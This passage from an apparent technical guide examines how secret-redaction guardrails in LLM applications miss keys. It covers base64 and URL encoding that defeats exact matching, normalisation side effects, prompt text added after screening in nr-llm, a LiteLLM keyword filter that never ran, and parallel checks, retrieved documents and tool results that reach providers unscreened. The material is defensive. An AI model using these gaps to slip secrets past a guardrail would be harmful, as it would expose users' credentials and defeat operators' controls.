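A redactor that has a list of real passwords can search for them exactly, without any pattern. But it finds only the bytes on its list. The password from the earlier database example, `h7Wq2!x9`, can take several forms in one pipeline:

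| Where it appears | What the text contains | Exact search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | `h7Wq2!x9` | Yes |
| Web address, with the exclamation mark encoded | `h7Wq2%21x9` | No |
| Basic login header, with the user name `app` | `YXBwOmg3V3EyIXg5` | No |

Anyone can quickly turn the last two back into the password. The search would also miss a cryptographic hash of the password, but recovering a long random password from its hash is impractical.

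Adding the encoded password to the list doesn't solve the problem. Base64 converts three bytes at a time, so the result depends on what comes before the password. Encoded on its own, `h7Wq2!x9` becomes `aDdXcTIheDk=`, which doesn't occur in the login header. The program that builds the header would have to add the header's complete encoded value to the list.

GitHub gives similar advice for Actions, its service for building and testing software automatically. Actions masks known secrets in logs mostly by searching for their exact text, so GitHub recommends also registering any sensitive value that a job derives from a secret. It also warns against storing a block of JSON as one secret, because a program may print only one field, or the whole block with different spacing, and neither matches the registered text.

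Scanners that search by pattern can decode the text first. The enterprise version of Vectorize's memory store for AI agents decodes base64 passages, scans the result and replaces the encoded original if it contains a secret. The basic version doesn't decode, so an encoded login header could remain in the agent's memory for a later conversation. *Secret Scanning Encoded and Archived Data*, by Leon of the scanner company Truffle Security, reports finding many secrets in encoded text and compressed files, though the company has a commercial interest in the subject.

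### Following a secret from its source

More information about a password is available when software looks it up than when a log filter later processes the same characters. Sim, an open-source system for running AI agents, uses this information to redact secrets. Its design note describes a registry for each agent run. When the run retrieves a configured secret, Sim adds the exact value and its name to the registry. Before sending text to a model provider, a trace or another outside destination, Sim replaces the value with its name, for example `{{STRIPE_KEY}}`. An engineer can then see which key a failed request used without seeing its value.

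This approach can catch a simple password such as "sunshine", which LangWatch's rules may leave readable. But because Sim replaces a listed value wherever it appears, a weather report in the same run could read "six hours of `{{ADMIN_PASSWORD}}`", and a reader could guess the password from the sentence.

Sim replaces only values of at least eight characters, to reduce such accidental matches. In a million random digits, a given four-digit number appears about 100 times, but a given eight-digit number has only about a 1% chance of appearing at all. Because of this minimum length, a four-digit PIN stays readable, which is an acknowledged limit of Sim.

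Secrets can also remain in storage after the run that used them ends. If an agent writes a key to a file and another run reads the file a month later, the key is no longer in the current registry. Sim therefore stores an encrypted record of the data's origin alongside files, tables and agent memory. If a run is about to send out data with an incomplete history, Sim withholds the content but keeps details such as the time and the type of error. Sim is more lenient with old stored data, because refusing to let a run read it could lock a team out of its own files. It allows the read and adds a note to an audit log.

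Sim's final replacement step still compares exact bytes, so it would miss the password in the login header. It also can't stop code that reveals a secret without producing the complete value. For such cases, Sim records which secrets each run used and under whose identity, so an operator can at least tell which ones to replace.

A label attached to the data itself can keep track of a value after it is re-encoded. If a tracked function receives a password marked "secret" and returns its base64 form, the system marks the result "secret" too, even though the bytes have changed. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, analyses which guarantees this kind of tracking can give for AI agents. The drawback is that labels can spread to data that doesn't contain the secret. A model's answer may depend on anything in its prompt, so if the prompt contains the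 password, a cautious system has to mark the whole answer "secret" even if the model ignored the password.

A coarser method tracks which files were opened instead of reading the data. grith's *Taint tracking* describes a security tool that records when an agent's session opens a sensitive file, such as a private key, and treats the session's later outgoing requests as riskier. Encoding the key doesn't change this record, but the tool can't determine whether a particular request contains the key.

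### How far to decode and what normalising destroys

Normalising a text twice with the same form gives the same result as normalising it once, but decoding a text a second time can change it further. A program may encode a configuration file as base64, put it into a JSON message and encode the message again, so that each round of decoding reveals only the next layer. Mondoo's *Decoding and Validating Secrets* describes an option that decodes one layer. The secret scanner Gitleaks can decode to a chosen depth, but according to the help text reproduced by Kali Linux, the default depth is zero.

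No fixed depth is enough for every text, and unlimited decoding could keep a server busy or fill its memory, especially with compressed files. A practical checker sets limits on both depth and size:

```
forms = [text]
repeat at most 3 times:
    decoded = latest form with its encoded passages decoded
    if decoded is the same as the latest form: stop
    add decoded to forms
check every form
if encoded passages still remain: treat the text as unchecked
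```

The last line matters because the text may still contain something the checker hasn't found when it reaches the limit. The checker also needs a rule for what counts as encoded. The word "password", for example, is valid base64 but decodes to six meaningless bytes, so the checker should keep a decoded passage only if it is readable text or a known file type.

Replacing text with its normalised form can damage it. NFKC changes "10⁹" to "109". It also splits "¼" into a 1, a slash and a 4, so an interest rate of 1¼% becomes 11⁄4%, which looks like 2.75%. If a program's source code contains a table for converting full-width digits to ordinary ones, NFKC makes the two columns identical. Even NFC replaces certain variant Chinese characters with their standard forms, which can change the characters in a Japanese family's name. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary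 text, and recommends it mainly for identifiers such as user names.

Normalising text can also hide a secret from a rule. The AWS rule from the OpenSRE example requires capital letters, so it misses a secret that an earlier step has converted to lower case. Anyone can still recover the secret by converting it back to upper case, because the format has no lower-case letters.

### Passing on the form that was checked

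For short values with a strict format, the safest method is to convert them once, check the result and use exactly that result. If an agent may email only approved addresses, for example, the application should decode and normalise the address, compare it with the list, and give that same string to the mail program. If the application checked a normalised copy but sent to the original, the mail program could interpret the original as a different address.

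Free text and code usually need to stay as the user wrote them. For these, an application can check the original together with its normalised and decoded copies, and act if any of them contains a problem. This catches both the full-width card number and the AWS key from the lower-case example. The extra checks take more computing time and can raise more false alarms.

To mask a match found in a copy, a redactor must map its position back to the original. If a message has "1¼%" before a card number, NFKC turns "¼" into three characters, so the card number starts two characters later in the copy. A redactor that applied the copy's positions to the original would start masking two characters too late and leave the first two digits visible, much like the position error in LiteLLM. Hugging Face's library tracks the alignment as it normalises. For encoded passages, it is simpler to replace the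 whole passage, as Vectorize does, because masking a few characters inside it could corrupt the rest.

Checking copies protects only against the forms that the checker produced. If a later step decodes another layer or applies a different normalisation, the application has to check the text again afterwards. A developer can test for such steps by running the redactor once more on the text that reaches each sink:

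redact(final text) = final text.

This test detects the card number leak when redaction runs before normalisation, because the second pass finds the ordinary digits. It would still miss a password in a base64 login header, so it should decode the final text before searching it.

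## Text added after the check or sent around it

A guardrail can check text in the form that the model will read and still miss part of the prompt. The software may add instructions, documents or tool results after the check, or a request may take a route where the check doesn't run.

### What the audit of nr-llm found

nr-llm, Netresearch's AI extension for TYPO3, checks answers and prompts in different parts of its code. Answers pass through a chain of processing steps, one of which runs the guardrails. These steps can't read the prompt, because Netresearch deliberately keeps message text out of the data they share. Netresearch's *ADR-087* (2026) therefore put the prompt guardrails earlier, in the code that prepares the request, where they can still rewrite the messages.

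The position of the answer guardrails affects retries as well as masking. A guardrail can reject an answer and trigger a retry, but while the guardrails ran outside the cache, the retry could return the stored copy of the rejected answer. Netresearch fixed this by moving the guardrails inside the cache, the same change that kept unmasked keys out of it.

ADR-087 states that screening covers every path that carries messages to a provider. On the same day, Netresearch's *ADR-089* (2026) reported that an audit had found three gaps in the secret filter. The functions that accept messages did screen what they received, but nr-llm added the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) afterwards:

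```
messages = screen(messages)
messages = system prompt + messages
send(messages)
```

If the system prompt contained a web address with a password in it, the provider received the password, although nr-llm would have masked the same address in a user's message. Only one function already screened the system prompt. The fix screens the final list:

```
messages = system prompt + messages
messages = screen(messages)
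send(messages)
```

Six places in the code used to add the system prompt without screening the result. All six now call a single function that adds the prompt and then screens the combined text. User messages now go through the filter twice, which is harmless because redacting them a second time changes nothing.

nr-llm also failed to mask the model's reasoning, which some providers return separately from the answer. A key masked as `sk-***` in the answer could appear in full in the reasoning, which nr-llm displays in its playground for trying out prompts. Netresearch added a field in which a guardrail can return masked reasoning. If a guardrail leaves this field empty, the reasoning stays as it was, so a custom redactor that handles only the answer still leaves keys in the reasoning unmasked.

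In nr-llm, text sent with an image, such as a question about a screenshot, used to take a separate path with no screening. nr-llm now screens that text before sending it. ADR-089 describes no matching change for the model's reply, and ADR-085 lists image results among those that pass through the answer guardrails untouched. A text filter also can't read a key shown in the image. A developer can test this by sending a screenshot of a fake key and asking the model to copy it out.

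Streaming has one remaining weakness. nr-llm adds and screens the system prompt only when the application asks for the first piece of the answer. Masking still happens before the request leaves. But if a guardrail refuses the prompt because of something in the system prompt, the error doesn't appear until the application asks for that first piece. An application that handles errors only when it makes the request may miss it. nr-llm's own prompt guardrail only masks, so the late error affects only guardrails that other developers write.

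### What Netresearch left unscreened

Netresearch doesn't mask the arguments that a model passes to a tool, because the tool needs the real values. For example, masking an access token would break a tool that uses it to log in to a server. But if the model passes the token to a web search tool, the token goes to an outside company.

Refusing the tool call avoids both problems. OpenAI's example for its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, includes a guardrail that rejects any tool call containing "sk-", with a message to remove secrets first. A real rule should require more characters, since "task-list" also contains "sk-". Masking is safe in copies kept for monitoring, because no tool runs on them. Grafana applies a broader set of rules to tool arguments, tool results and system prompts than to the model's prose.

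nr-llm also leaves embedding inputs unscreened. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that software can search for similar texts. Netresearch argues that masking the input would corrupt this meaning. The argument is stronger for names than for keys, since a random key contributes little meaning to a document, and the provider that computes the embedding receives the key in full. An operator who decides to mask keys should recompute the embeddings of documents that contained them, so that old and new entries remain comparable.

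### A keyword filter that checked nothing

The banned-keywords filter in LiteLLM's paid Enterprise edition is meant to block any prompt that contains a word on the operator's list. In June 2026, MITRE's *BerriAI litellm Completions banned_keywords.py async_pre_call_hook authorization* (2026) recorded a fault in the filter as CVE-2026-12797. On the completions interface, the check that should run before the model call did not examine the prompt.

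According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797*, administrators believed that their blocklist and safety checks were active, but "no input validation actually runs". Red Hat considers this a problem of misplaced confidence in a control, not a way to run code or steal data, and gives it a preliminary score of 4.3 out of 10. MITRE's record gives it 6.3 because it also counts small effects on confidentiality and availability.

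Which score fits better depends on the operator's list. For a list of swear words, Red Hat's assessment seems right. If a bank has banned the code name of a planned takeover, the failed filter lets that name reach an outside provider, a loss of confidentiality that Red Hat's score leaves out.

MITRE's record lists LiteLLM versions 1.82.0 to 1.82.5 as affected, and OSV's *CVE-2026-12797* (2026) includes all earlier versions too. An operator who upgraded to 1.82.3 to keep keys out of the guardrail log therefore still had the broken filter.

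It is less clear which version fixes the fault. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-51211 · Berriai · Litellm* (2026) recommends 1.82.6 or later, but may have inferred this from the last affected version. Neither MITRE nor OSV names a fixed version, and the field for it in Red Hat's *Bug 2491142 (CVE-2026-12797)* (2026) was still empty on 23 June. Operators should upgrade, but also need to test the filter afterwards.

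LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail*, a guide for developers, describes two ways to write a guardrail, and the choice between them affects how likely such gaps are. A developer can write a separate function for each stage of a request, but must then handle every type of call, including chat, text completion and embedding. In the simpler method, the developer writes one function and LiteLLM passes it the text extracted from the request, so individual guardrails don't need their own code to find the text in each type of request.

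Logs alone can't show that a filter works, because a filter that receives no text logs zero violations, just like one that checks the text and finds nothing. LiteLLM can return a list of the guardrails that ran on a request, except when the answer is streamed. An empty list shows that no guardrail ran, but an entry doesn't prove that the guardrail checked the whole prompt. A better test is to set the filter to block a harmless word, send that word through every type of call the gateway accepts, and check that each call is refused.

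A misspelled guardrail name can also leave a check inactive. Since version 1.111.0, LiteLLM rejects unknown names when an administrator assigns them to a key or team.

### Fixed order and parallel checks

Cloudera runs its guardrails in an order that customers can't change. After the model call, it masks personal data or restores the original values, runs the customer's own output checks, and then sends tool calls to one judge and ordinary answers to another. Restoring values first gives the tool-call judge the real values it needs. But the judge for ordinary answers also receives the restored names, which exposes them to an outside company if one runs that judge.

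The customer's own input checks run after masking. If one of these checks looks up the user's account and adds account details to the prompt, no later input step masks those details. The customer can't move the masking step, so the check itself has to mask whatever it adds.

TrueFoundry distinguishes guardrails that rewrite text from those that only validate it. Rewriting guardrails run one after another because each works on the previous one's output. The operator sets their order with priority numbers, and they all finish before the model call. Validators don't change the text, so they can't interfere with each other, and TrueFoundry can run them alongside the model call to save time.

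Like LiteLLM's `during_call` checks, these validators can stop the answer from reaching the user, but the provider still receives the prompt. Cancelling the call may stop the answer, but it doesn't remove the prompt from the provider's logs.

Products also differ in what they do when a parallel check fails:

| | TrueFoundry | LiteLLM | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| When input checks run in parallel | For validators | If the operator chooses `during_call` | By default |
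| Model call after a failed check | Cancelled | Continues, at full cost | May already have used tokens |
| Tools | Have their own checks, which finish before the tool runs | Not covered by the input check | May already have run |

The LiteLLM entry comes from *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, LiteLLM's guide to using an outside guardrail service. The guide recommends running checks before and after the model call for blocking, and running them in parallel with the call only for monitoring.

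A late check result is more serious when the agent can use tools. An agent might cancel a customer's order before the check on the customer's message fails. The customer then sees an error even though the order has already been canceled. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises making the agent wait for the check when starting the agent early would be too costly or risky. It also recommends placing validation next to the tool that performs the action, and shows a cancellation tool that needs a person's approval.

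Masking that runs in parallel with the request is also unreliable. LiteLLM warns that a guardrail's edits may arrive after the request has been sent. The masking might finish in time on a slow test machine but not in production, so passing a test is weak evidence that it works.

Under these rules, switching a TrueFoundry secret detector from masking keys to blocking prompts that contain them can leak a key, even though blocking sounds stricter. Masking removes the key before the request is sent. A detector that blocks is a validator, so it can run in parallel with the request, and the key may reach the provider before the block takes effect. One sentence in TrueFoundry's documentation says that input guardrails always run before the request goes to the model, but by the documentation's own description of the sequence, this is true only of guardrails that rewrite the prompt.

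If a service handles a million prompts a day and its check takes 0.3 seconds, running the check in parallel with the call to the provider saves users up to 83 hours of waiting a day. If the check rejects 1% of prompts, 10,000 rejected prompts reach the provider each day. That may be acceptable for rude messages, but not for customers' medical records. Checks that protect secrets should therefore finish before the call, while checks on tone or topic can usually run at the same time.

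### Documents and tool results that arrive late

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they look up documents related to a user's question and add passages from them to the prompt. The search needs the question first, so a natural order is to check the question, search, and then call the model. AWS's *Guidance for Securing Sensitive Data in RAG Applications Using Amazon Bedrock* describes this order. A guardrail checks the user's prompt, a single step retrieves the passages and generates the answer, and a guardrail checks the answer. The input check can't cover passages that the application hasn't retrieved yet.

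If a passage contains a customer's card number, the output check may keep it from the user, but the model has already received it. In a separate article, AWS proposes redacting documents before storing them for search. The redactor then processes each document once, with no delay for users, and the number never enters the prompt. However, a new redaction rule requires processing the stored documents again, and staff who are allowed to see the number can't get it from the assistant. For such cases, AWS describes a second design that controls access by role.

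Some applications paste retrieved passages into the system prompt. These passages can go unchecked with TrueFoundry, which removes system prompts from the text it sends to every guardrail except one outside service. LiteLLM had a similar gap on its route for Anthropic's message format until version 1.103.0, when guardrails began scanning the main system prompt. Operators can turn that scan off, but LiteLLM still scans system messages within the conversation on that route, because they come from the client. Claude Code, for example, sends details of its environment in such messages.

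Each time an agent calls a tool, it adds the result to the earlier text and sends it all to the model. In OpenAI's toolkit, input guardrails check only the user's initial message, and only for the first agent in a chain. Separate tool guardrails can check results, but they don't apply to OpenAI's hosted tools or to built-in ones such as the shell tool. So if a shell command prints a configuration file, any key in the file can enter the next prompt without either kind of guardrail checking it.

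TrueFoundry checks results from connected tools before the model receives them. It also lets operators choose how many messages the input guardrails read: all of them, the last one, or the last N. If an agent's request adds three tool results and then a user's message, guardrails that read only the last message would skip all three results. Reading the last ten messages would cover them, but would miss some results from an agent that adds twelve at once.

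### Checking each source or the assembled prompt

Checking each text on arrival keeps the work small. If a conversation grows to 40 messages, one per request, checking only the new one takes 40 checks in total. Checking the whole history every time takes

1 + 2 + ... + 40 = 820.

If a guardrail wrongly blocks a harmless message that stays in the history, repeated checks may also block every later request. Checking each document when it arrives lets the application discard one that fails and answer from the others. It also gives a guard model a short text to judge, which avoids much of the dilution that *LongGuard* measured.

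Joining two texts can create a secret that neither contained in a recognisable form. Suppose a template ends in `DB_PASSWORD=` and a tool returns `sunshine42`. A rule that requires both the label and a value matches neither part alone, but it matches the assembled line.

Separate checks also fail when a developer adds a new source and forgets to add a check for it. A check on the final list covers new sources automatically, as long as they are added to the list before the check runs and the guardrail doesn't skip their message type.

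If the final check treats the prompt as one long text, it can't apply different rules to a trusted instruction and an unknown web page. LiteLLM lets custom guardrails read the messages as a structured list that keeps each message's role. TYPO3's *Architecture Decision Records*, the index of nr-llm's design decisions, includes later records titled "Injected Context Carries A Data Class" and "System Prompt Carries A Data Class". The titles suggest that nr-llm now labels injected context and system prompts by sensitivity.

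Most applications can run both kinds of check if each runs at a different stage. A guard model can check each document and tool result on arrival, when the text is short and its origin is known. Pattern-based redaction can then run on the whole message list just before sending, since it is fast and still detects a key surrounded by harmless text.

The planted-secret test for traces also works here if a small program replaces the model provider and records every request it receives. The developer puts fake keys in the system prompt, a user's message, a retrieved document, a tool result and the text beside an image, then runs the test with streaming off and on. The program has to record requests at the provider's end because a log entry from inside the application may show the prompt before the last step adds text to it.
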